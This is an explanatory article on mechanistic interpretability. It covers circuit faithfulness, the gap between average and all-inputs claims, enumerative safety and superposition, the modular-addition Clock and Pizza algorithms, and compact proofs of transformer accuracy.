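# Complete explanations of neural networks on a narrow set of inputs, and claims about all inputs

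## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and about which inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms of the network's parts and the numbers that pass between them. Training sets a network's weights automatically, so nobody writes down the procedure that the weights carry out. Researchers have to recover it afterwards, much as an engineer reconstructs source code from a compiled program. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the most ambitious version of this aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

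That aim is still distant for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes mechanistic explanations as often incomplete and hard to scale. Researchers do have detailed accounts of single behaviors, such as how one small network adds numbers modulo 113, or how the language model GPT-2 picks the right name to finish a sentence. Each account has a domain, the set of inputs it is meant to cover. An explanation is locally complete if it accounts for all of the network's behavior of interest on its domain and makes no claims about other inputs.

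Safety questions are rarely limited to such a small set of inputs. For example, whether a model will ever deceive its operator depends partly on how it behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. How much a locally complete explanation can help with such questions depends on exactly what it claims, and stating that requires some terms.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Every position in the text then has a running vector, and each component of the network takes that vector as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and this way of describing transformers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for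 Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over positions in the text, takes a weighted sum of the information at those positions, and adds the result to the stream. This is how the end of a sentence can depend on a name at its beginning. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. With ReLU, the function used in the original transformer, a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so a neuron that matters on one input can contribute nothing on another.

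After the last layer, the network converts the stream into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to come next.

Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer L is a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to L

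Here h_0 is the vector for the token itself, and the other terms are what each layer's attention heads and MLP added. A researcher can therefore remove one term and see what changes. But later components take the stream as input, so removing an early term also changes the terms they add.

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a behavior. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) gives the usual formal definition. The model is a graph G, whose nodes are components and whose edges are the direct paths from one component to another, and a circuit C is a subgraph of G. The behavior has no formal definition. Researchers represent it with a dataset, so the circuit depends on the prompts they choose. They usually generate the dataset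 from a task distribution, a rule for drawing test inputs, such as sentence templates filled with random names. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary".

To test a circuit, researchers ablate every component outside it by replacing the component's output with a reference value. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, perhaps one with different names.

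The choice of ablation method can change which heads are included in the circuit. Suppose a head adds the same vector on every prompt in the dataset. Zero ablation removes the vector and may wreck the output. If the head never produces zero, the damage comes partly from giving later layers an input they don't normally receive. Mean ablation and resampling within the dataset both replace the vector with an identical one, so the output doesn't change and the head is left out of the circuit. Leaving it out is reasonable for that dataset, but the result doesn't show what the head does on prompts where its output differs.

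Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full network's behavior:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance, which Rai and colleagues define as the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a competing wrong one. G is the full network, C is the circuit alone with the rest of the network ablated, and ∅ is the baseline with the circuit ablated too. Suppose the logit of "Mary" exceeds the logit of "John" by 3.5 in the full network, 0.5 in the baseline, and 2.9 in the circuit alone. Then f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. Subtracting the baseline excludes the part of the difference that is present without the circuit.

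The score f can be above 1 or below 0. A circuit that favored "Mary" by 3.8 would score 1.1, because ablation had removed components that were working against the right answer. One that favored her by 0.2 would score −0.1, worse than the baseline. Discovery methods generally look for the smallest set of edges that scores at least a target of about 0.8 or more on held-out prompts. Barez and colleagues say that a typical circuit explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behavior, and they warn that components outside it may still do important work, such as handling edge cases.

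A reported score also usually summarizes many prompts, which can hide failures on individual ones. Suppose a test has two prompts, and on each the full network's gap is 3 and the baseline's is 0. A circuit with a gap of 7 on the first prompt and −1 on the second has an average gap of 3, and so a perfect score of 1, even though, unlike the full network, it picks "John" on the second prompt.

### Three claims of different strength

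That example depends on the difference between a claim about an average and a claim about every case. Let X be the set of all inputs the network can receive, D a domain inside X, and P a task distribution over D. Let e(x) be the explanation's error on input x, meaning the distance between what the network does and what the explanation predicts, and let ε be the largest acceptable error. For claims about safety, let b(x) be 1 if the network's output on x is harmful and 0 if not, and let δ be the highest acceptable rate of harmful outputs.

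| Claim | About an explanation | About harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average claim | The mean of e(x), for x drawn from P, is at most ε | The probability that b(x) = 1, for x drawn from P, is at most δ |
| Worst-case claim | For every x in D, e(x) ≤ ε | For every x in D, b(x) = 0 |
| All-inputs claim | For every x in X, e(x) ≤ ε | For every x in X, b(x) = 0 |

An all-inputs claim implies the worst-case claim for any D, which implies the average claim for any P on D. The converses do not hold in general. If errors range from 0 to 1, an explanation can have an average error of 0.001 and still be entirely wrong on one prompt in a thousand. An average error of exactly zero does rule out error on every input in D, provided D is finite and P gives every input some probability. But establishing that the average is exactly zero requires a proof or a check of every input in D. Checking every input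 is easy for addition modulo 113, which has only 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers, but not for most language tasks.

Even a worst-case claim with zero error on D implies nothing, by itself, about inputs outside D. For example, the function that returns a whole number x unchanged and the function that returns the remainder of x after division by 113 disagree on every integer except those from 0 to 112, so testing only on 0 to 112 can't distinguish them. More generally, any function that matches the original on D passes every test on D, whatever its values elsewhere. With k possible outputs and n inputs outside D, kⁿ functions pass.

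A mechanistic explanation uses more information than a table of inputs and outputs, because it describes how the weights act. The same weights process every input, which is probably the best reason to hope that something carries over from D to the rest of X. But an explanation of how the weights act on D describes the parts of the network that matter on D. Extending it to other inputs requires a further premise, for instance that no other part of the network starts to affect the output there. The explanation's agreement with the network on D does not establish that premise.

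### How many inputs there are

GPT-2, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), is small by current standards, and circuit researchers still use it often. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and takes inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, so there are 50,257^1,024, or about 10^4,814, possible full-length inputs. Including shorter inputs adds about 0.002 percent.

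Rai and colleagues studied 32 variants of four tasks, using 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 more to test it. The total of 25,600 prompts makes this a fairly large study. Testing ten times as many would still leave about 10^4,809 inputs for each tested prompt, instead of 10^4,810.

Nearly all of these inputs are gibberish that no ordinary user would type, but even the sensible ones are too many to test. If only two tokens made sense at each of the 1,024 positions, there would still be 2^1,024 inputs, or about 10^308. An attacker could also type gibberish. No testing program can cover this many inputs, so a claim about all inputs to a language model would need a basis other than testing.

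### Enumerative safety

The most ambitious proposal is to enumerate a network's parts instead of its inputs. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, describes it in an informal essay, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He writes that people want safety claims such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning is normally "concerned with expected values over a distribution". In the terms above, people want all-inputs claims for safety, but the field normally produces average claims. The parts Olah has in mind are features, the units of what a network represents, which are often directions in its activations that correspond to concepts. He hopes that a complete set of them would offer "a hook to enumerate over", but calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

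Ruling out a behavior by accounting for everything in the network that could produce it is called enumerative safety. The phrase appears in the author contributions section of *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper that Olah mostly drafted. That section credits Nelson Elhage with recognizing the idea's potential importance and Dario Amodei with articulating it further. The paper describes the goal as "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". This is appealing because there are 10^4,814 possible inputs but perhaps only millions or billions of features. If the list of features and their connections is complete, checking it covers inputs that nobody has tried.

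A list of features would not be enough, according to a footnote in the paper. Any model that represents the world well will represent deception too, for example to follow the plot of a novel, so we should not expect to find a model with no feature for deceptive behavior. It would be more useful to show that the deception features take no part in certain named circuits, which requires a full account of the connections as well.

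The larger obstacle is the one in the paper's title. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons, by giving them directions that overlap slightly instead of standing at right angles. It bears directly on explanations of narrow domains. Suppose feature i has strength x_i and a direction w_i of length 1. Projecting the activations onto w_i gives

x_i + Σ x_j (w_i · w_j), summed over the other features j

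The researchers often found that features which occur together had perpendicular directions in their toy networks. On a domain where only such features occur, every term in the sum is zero and the projection measures feature i exactly. On an input with a feature j that never occurs in the domain, and for which w_i · w_j = 0.3, the measurement is off by 0.3 x_j. The claim "this direction measures feature i" is therefore true for every input in the domain but false for this one. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers understanding networks one narrow sub-distribution at a time and finds this insufficient for the same reason, because safety needs "mechanistic accounts that hold for the full distribution (and off distribution)".

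The same toy networks show how much worst-case behavior can differ from average behavior. The researchers perturbed the inputs by up to a tenth of their average size, in whichever direction did the most harm, and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. More training data might not help, since superposition can minimize the average loss even with unlimited data. The researchers were hesitant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

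Attempts to enumerate a model's features have so far fallen well short. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah discussed a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into features, that had extracted 13 million features from a Claude model, including some for San Francisco neighborhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, which suggested that it had at least a hundred times as many features, most of them very rare. Features below some level of rarity may be impossible to extract without a breakthrough in method. Olah calls the rare features less important because they are uncommon, which is fair for a claim about average behavior, but a feature that is active once in a billion tokens can falsify a claim about all inputs just as a common one can.

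Some researchers have since given up on the full program. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why the interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved from complete reverse engineering to work that it can check against concrete tasks on current models. Others keep the larger aim because they think partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure. They have a point about the alternatives, since, as Barez and colleagues observe, behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Without a full enumeration, researchers can still narrow the set of inputs until they can account for all of it. The network that adds modulo 113 is a good example of this approach.

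## Modular addition: an explanation that covers every valid input

Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17 rather than 130. Clocks work modulo 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and studied its weights and activations to find out how it did so. They write in the abstract that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm".

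The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input is three tokens, "a b =", and its output at the third position is a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers, about 3,830. It soon answered those correctly but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the network to explain it. Memorizing the training pairs can't produce right answers for the other 70 percent, so by the end the network was using some general method.

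### How the network adds

The method places each number a from 0 to 112 on a circle at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113. With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle once, in order. With k = 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the one before, and the sequence goes around 14 times. The network's embedding (the table that gives each token its vector) stores each number's position on several of these circles as cos(w_k·a) and sin(w_k·a). Later parts of the network make significant use of five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies.

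To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. Write α for the angle of a, which is w_k·a, and β for the angle of b. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two with a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The sum α + β is w_k(a + b), the angle of a + b. The remainder takes care of itself, because adding 113 to a number moves it a whole number of turns around the circle. The network then scores each candidate answer c with a third identity:

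cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k·c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k·c)

For a given c, cos(w_k·c) and sin(w_k·c) are constants, so this step is only a weighted sum, which the output matrices can compute. The logit for c is the sum of the resulting cosines, one for each of the five frequencies. When c is the right answer, each of these cosines reaches its maximum of 1.

Here are the scores for a = 50 and b = 80, with equal weight on each frequency:

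| Frequency k | c = 17 (right) | c = 18 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

Among the wrong answers, 33 and 1 tie for the highest score. Since the score depends only on a + b − c, the right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong answers by 2.41 for every pair of numbers. The margin would be much smaller with only one frequency. With k = 14 alone, the answer 25 would score 0.998 and the right answer 1, but k = 35 gives 25 a score of −0.99.

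The real network weights the frequencies unequally. Their strengths in the MLP's output range from about 42 for k = 35 to about 67 for k = 42. The table therefore shows an idealized version of the algorithm, and whether the network follows it has to be tested empirically.

### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence, one of which is that the network's weights and activations are periodic. A Fourier transform splits a function into waves of different frequencies. In the transform of the embedding, only six of the 56 possible frequencies are non-negligible. The logits over all input pairs have just 20 significant components, all at the five key frequencies.

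Another piece of evidence comes from the weights between the MLP neurons and the logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, account for nearly all of this matrix, with a remainder below 0.55 percent of its size. Along each direction, a single wave in a + b explains 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the MLP's activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 percent of the variance in the logits.

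For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85 percent of the neuron's variance. The other 79 fit less well.

Lastly, they changed the network and measured its loss on the test pairs. The loss on one pair is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so lower is better. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of ln(113), about 4.73.

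| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted expressions | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove every frequency from the logits except the key ones | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's output | 5.27 |

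Removing even one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly. This is strong evidence that the network depends almost entirely on these frequencies.

Three of the changes make the network better at its task by removing something that the algorithm doesn't include. This is also evidence that the explanation and the network differ slightly, because the removed parts had a mildly harmful effect that the formula leaves out. Nanda and colleagues made other simplifications too. For example, removing the path that carries information around the MLP roughly tripled or quadrupled the loss, but they ignored this path because the loss was still tiny without it.

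The 95 percent figure supports an average claim about the explanation, in the previous section's terms. It summarizes 113³ (about 1.4 million) logits, so the fit could be much worse for some input pairs than for others.

### Checking every pair

The claim that the network adds correctly is much more secure, because the researchers could run it on every valid pair. Across all of the roughly 8,940 pairs they hadn't used for training, the average loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which makes the total about 0.002. A single wrong answer would have added at least ln(2) ≈ 0.69 to that total, because the network would have given the right answer a probability of at most one half. So it got every test pair right, and it had reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pairs long before.

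This is a worst-case claim about the whole domain, derived from an average. The step works only because the domain is small and the average is tiny. Some of the other networks in the paper, trained with dropout, had test losses between 0.2 and 0.5 and an accuracy of about 99.6 percent. That leaves around 35 wrong answers, and someone has to check the individual results to find which pairs produced them.

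This argument doesn't rely on sines or cosines, so a person who knew nothing about the inside of the network could run the same test and reach the same conclusion. The conclusion would hold equally well if the network were a lookup table. The mechanistic explanation adds an account of why the answers are right and correct predictions about what happens when someone removes parts of the network.

### Other inputs and other networks

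The 12,769 valid inputs are 0.86 percent of the sequences the network can receive. Its vocabulary has 114 tokens (the 113 numbers and "="), and its input has three positions, so there are 114³ = 1,481,544 possible sequences. The invalid ones include "80 = 50", "= = =" and "50 80 17".

These sequences have no right answer, but the network still produces logits for them, and the explanation gives little reason to trust any particular prediction of those logits. Part of the analysis relies on the third token always being "=". When it is, the vector from which the heads compute their attention is constant, and each head gives only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of its attention to the "=". Nanda and colleagues used both facts to reduce the attention pattern to a simple function of a and b. If the third token is 17, that vector changes, and neither fact is guaranteed to hold. This would matter a great deal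 for a network that could do harm on some of the other 99 percent of its inputs, though it hardly matters for one that only adds.

The details are also specific to one trained network. When the researchers repeated the training from four other random starting points, they found the same general algorithm with three or four key frequencies instead of five, and different ones each time. When they varied the amount of training data, the sum of cosines explained 99.0 percent of the variance in the logits of a network trained on 70 percent of the pairs, but only 63.9 percent for one trained on 80 percent. Both networks had test losses below 10⁻⁶, so both added correctly on every test pair, and their answers did not show this difference.

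### The Clock and the Pizza

Within a year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that very similar networks use a different algorithm to add. They named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Their networks added modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input.

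Both algorithms begin by placing a and b on circles. The Clock then adds the two angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines together. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, which is somewhere inside the circle, just as toppings lie all over a pizza and not only on its rim. The midpoint lies on the line through the center at the angle w_k(a + b)/2, and the MLP then has to double that angle. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons produce easily, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The contribution of each frequency to the logit for c is then

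|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart a and b are. For example, 50 + 80 and 65 + 65 both equal 17 modulo 113. With the five frequencies from the earlier example and equal weights, the Clock gives 17 a score of 5 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 5 for 65 + 65 but only 3.88 for 50 + 80.

For some pairs the first factor is close to zero. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the center, so a network with only this circle could not distinguish the two sums, although 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10. Trained networks avoid this by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut the embedding of a constant-attention network down to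 one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. Three circles gave 91.4 percent, and six gave 100 percent.

To find out which algorithm the network used, they compared its logits on single circles with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 percent. A formula can therefore explain three quarters of the variance and still lack a factor that determines which inputs are hardest for the network.

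Zhong and colleagues also found networks that fit neither description. Only about 34 percent of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or in more complicated curves, and they left most of the analysis of those networks for later. They included only networks with perfect validation accuracy, so perfect accuracy is weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses.

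### One algorithm after all?

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these algorithms are versions of a single one. They studied transformers of both types and plain MLP networks, with one to four layers. In the first layer of every network, the input to a typical neuron was a wave in a plus a wave in b, both at the same frequency.

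They relate this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. This works exactly for 91 because 91 = 7 × 13. It can't work exactly for 113, which is prime, so the networks use an approximation. For each frequency, a neuron is active when the answer is in a certain group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Each group contains many candidates, but only the right answer fits the groups at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

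The account is deliberately abstract. It describes a strategy that different networks can carry out with different low-level steps, so the Clock and the Pizza could both be instances of it. This makes it more general than the earlier accounts, but it gives less detail about what any particular set of weights does.

Some of the same researchers then questioned whether the Clock exists in trained networks. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. In both, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed a filled disc, the shape expected from the Pizza. Across 703 trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure. Neurons in both kinds responded most strongly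 when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

That conclusion directly challenges the 2023 account, since the network Nanda and colleagues studied has ordinary attention and was the original example of a Clock. The new experiments used a modulus of 59 and different training settings, so they don't settle what happens inside that particular network. The 2023 measurements also remain valid, and a sum of cosines does explain 95 percent of the variance in that network's logits. But the description of how the network gets from the two embeddings to that sum is in doubt.

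### Work in 2026

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier work had identified what single neurons do but had not fully explained how the neurons together produce the right answer. The paper offers what it calls a "full mechanistic interpretation" of a network with 512 neurons and no attention that adds modulo 23.

In their account, each neuron contributes a useful signal mixed with noise. The neurons' waves start at different points, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds them up. The remaining noise shows up in an idealized version of the network, where the sum of x and y gets the highest logit but the doubles 2x and 2y get smaller peaks. For 5 + 9, the logits are proportional to 10.5 for the right answer, 14; 4.75 for each of 10 and 18; and −1 for everything else. The proof assumes that neurons square their inputs,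 whereas the trained network uses ReLU. He and colleagues justify the substitution by showing that the trained network's accuracy stayed at 100 percent when they replaced ReLU with squaring.

A network's algorithm doesn't determine which neurons carry it out. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 from the same data and starting weights, but varied how the training procedure distributed corrections among neurons. Under a standard procedure, the computation was spread over the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When they equalized the size of the corrections, it was spread over the equivalent of about 254. Their checks indicated that the networks used the same algorithm in both cases, and test accuracy differed by only about two percentage points, but the networks with the more spread-out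 computation were more robust to random deletion of neurons.

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the question of which circuit a trained network has from why training produces it. They consider the second question not yet fully answered and derive part of an answer from the statistics of the training data. A good answer would help with generalizing from one network to others, because it could be used to predict which networks will learn which mechanism.

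### What "fully reverse-engineered" meant

The phrase was accurate in a limited sense. Nanda and colleagues found an algorithm that gives the right answer for every valid pair, matched it to most of the network's parts, and showed that the network fails without the frequencies the algorithm uses. Much of their explanation has survived, and later accounts still describe networks that put numbers on circles and combine several frequencies.

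They still had not explained every step. They had no good fit for 79 of the neurons, and they showed what the MLP computes but did not fully explain how its ReLU neurons compute it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes a similar point about the Pizza account, in which Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the MLP's role by listing its outputs for all possible inputs. The paper proposes that the layer approximates an integral. In 2025, McCracken and colleagues still listed basic questions as open. One was how many neurons a network needs for each frequency, which they think must be answered to fully understand the task.

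None of these revisions affected the claim that the network adds correctly, because that claim rested on running every pair. If there had been too many pairs to run, and researchers had inferred the network's reliability from its mechanism, the difference between the Clock and the Pizza would have been important. The distance between a and b has no effect on the score in the Clock, but certain distances are weak points in the Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues left their constant-attention network with a single circle, its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. Researchers who believed that the network was a Clock would have had no reason to test those values more than others.

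## Proving a claim over every input in a finite domain

When a domain has too many inputs to test them all, a proof can replace testing, and an explanation of how the network works can make the proof short enough to be practical. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on networks small enough to run on every input, so they could compare what they proved with the networks' actual performance.

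They trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, and each network trained on 384,000 of them. The vocabulary contains only the 64 numbers, so the domain includes every four-token sequence the network can receive, whereas the modular addition network could also receive many meaningless sequences.

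Each network has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 7, 40, 38 the head gives 40 roughly 92 percent of its attention. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of sequences and made about 13,000 errors each.

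### Three proofs of different lengths

All the theorems have the same form:

The mean of f(x), for x drawn from P, is at least b

Here f(x) is 1 if the network answers x correctly and 0 otherwise, and P gives every sequence the same probability, so b is a lower bound on accuracy. Other scores and distributions fit the same template.

A proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and outputs b, and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs, and they don't count the time people spend studying the network beforehand. Their argument assumes exact arithmetic, and they leave computers' rounding errors for later work.

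A program that always outputs 0 meets the requirement and is useless. A program that runs the network on every sequence gives the exact accuracy, at the greatest cost. The researchers wrote 102 programs in all, and these three show the trade-off:

| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees (average over 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
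| Cubic | The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | Larger numbers also get more attention, whatever the last number is | 2²¹ | 0.702 |

The computation needed for the cubic proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size because the program only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. In the sequence 12, 7, 40, 25, for example, the network computes its answer at the last number, and 12 and 7 are the other numbers that could draw attention away from 40. For any wrong answer, either 12 or 7 favors it at least as much as the other does. Leaving aside small effects of position, a network that is right on both 12, 12, 40, 25 and 7, 7, 40, 25 must therefore also be right on 12, 7, 40, 25. The program assumes the least favorable order for each sequence it checks.

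The sub-cubic proof groups inputs more coarsely. Numbers far enough below the largest get so little attention that the program can assume each does as much damage as the worst of them. The required gap is usually between 1 and 5. In the network the researchers studied most closely, about 6.9 percent of sequences had a number inside the gap, and the proof counts all of these sequences as errors.

Proofs save much more computation on longer sequences. With twenty numbers there are about 1.3 × 10³⁶ inputs, and running them all would take roughly 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4 percent. This is the clearest case in which an explanation supported a guarantee over a domain too large to test exhaustively.

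### Pessimal ablation

A proof's conclusion has to hold whatever the unexplained part of the network does, so Gross and colleagues set that part to the values that hurt performance most. They call this pessimal ablation. Ordinary ablation, which replaces the unexplained part with zeros or an average, can't guarantee that the conclusion holds for other values.

One small part of the attention score, for example, depends on a number's position in the sequence. When the researchers replaced this part with zeros, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, which would be enough to call the part unimportant in an ordinary circuit analysis. A proof still has to allow for the possibility that this part shifts attention toward the wrong number on every sequence.

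A proof can also be pessimistic in this way by combining worst cases that never occur together. For example, if one path through a network adds k to a score and another subtracts the same k, where k can be anything from 0 to 10, the total effect is always zero. A proof that takes the minimum of each path separately gets 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so its lower bound on the total is −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one path into the other before taking the minimums. Without that step, the guarantee of the sub-cubic proof fell from 0.702 to 0.349 for the same networks and explanation.

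### How small errors compound

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The strongest pattern in the product, in which the score rises with the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix and multiplied what was left. In one network, these leftovers changed the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighboring numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale, so the leftovers have little effect.

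Computing the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices, which takes more operations than the shortest proofs allow. These proofs must instead bound the product using the sizes of the separate matrices. One method gives a bound of 43, as large as the difference in score between numbers six apart. Two methods that need less computation give 97 and 2,732. The last is about six times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so it rules out nothing.

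These bounds are so loose because they assume that each matrix amplifies the error from the one before it as much as possible. Most of the errors actually cancel, but proving this with little compute would require knowing why they cancel. Switching to the bounds on the leftovers that take the least compute cut the guaranteed accuracy from 0.675 to 0.316. A crude bound on a different path, which bypasses the attention head, reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0000034, or about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million.

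Proving a claim over every input is harder for larger networks. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross says that matrix multiplication is manageable even in a big model. The nonlinear functions between the multiplications cause the difficulty, because a proof has to consider all the ways they might interact, and that can take as much computation as running the model on every input.

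### What a bound of 0.953 leaves open

A guarantee of 0.953 leaves about 787,000 sequences on which the proof does not exclude an error. Each network actually made about 13,000 errors, so it answered most of those sequences correctly, but the proof doesn't identify which ones. The theorem covers every input in the sense that every input enters the average accuracy it bounds, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer on each one.

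The program also proves a stronger, worst-case claim, that the model answers every one of 15.99 million sequences correctly. It sorts the sequences into cases and counts a sequence as correct only if its case guarantees the right answer. Researchers can also bound the accuracy for any other distribution over the same inputs by weighting the cases differently. The bound would be zero if an attacker chose only sequences from cases without that guarantee.

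A proof that a network never does something harmful would have to rule out harm on every input, which corresponds to a bound of exactly 1. Gross told Filan that the same strategy can be applied to the claim that no bad input exists, though the bounds might be much worse.

Most earlier work on verifying neural networks proves worst-case claims about much smaller domains. A typical result is that no small change to one particular input can change the network's answer, but this does not cover inputs farther away. The usual method tracks the range of values each part of the network could take as the input varies, splitting into cases where necessary. It requires the network's weights but not an explanation of what they do.

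### A bound on the modular addition MLP

*Modular addition without black-boxes* replaces Zhong and colleagues' exhaustive check of the Pizza's MLP with a calculation, for networks that add modulo 59. The calculation relies on the integral that the layer approximates, with φ running from −π to π:

∫ ReLU(cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(w_k·c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the score that picks out the correct answer c. Each neuron has its own angle φ and computes the expression under the integral at that angle. Adding up the neurons' outputs approximates the integral, much as adding up rectangles approximates the area under a curve, with one rectangle per neuron. The trained weights fit this account well. The angle in a neuron's output weights was almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights, as the formula requires, and the angles were spread fairly evenly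 around the circle.

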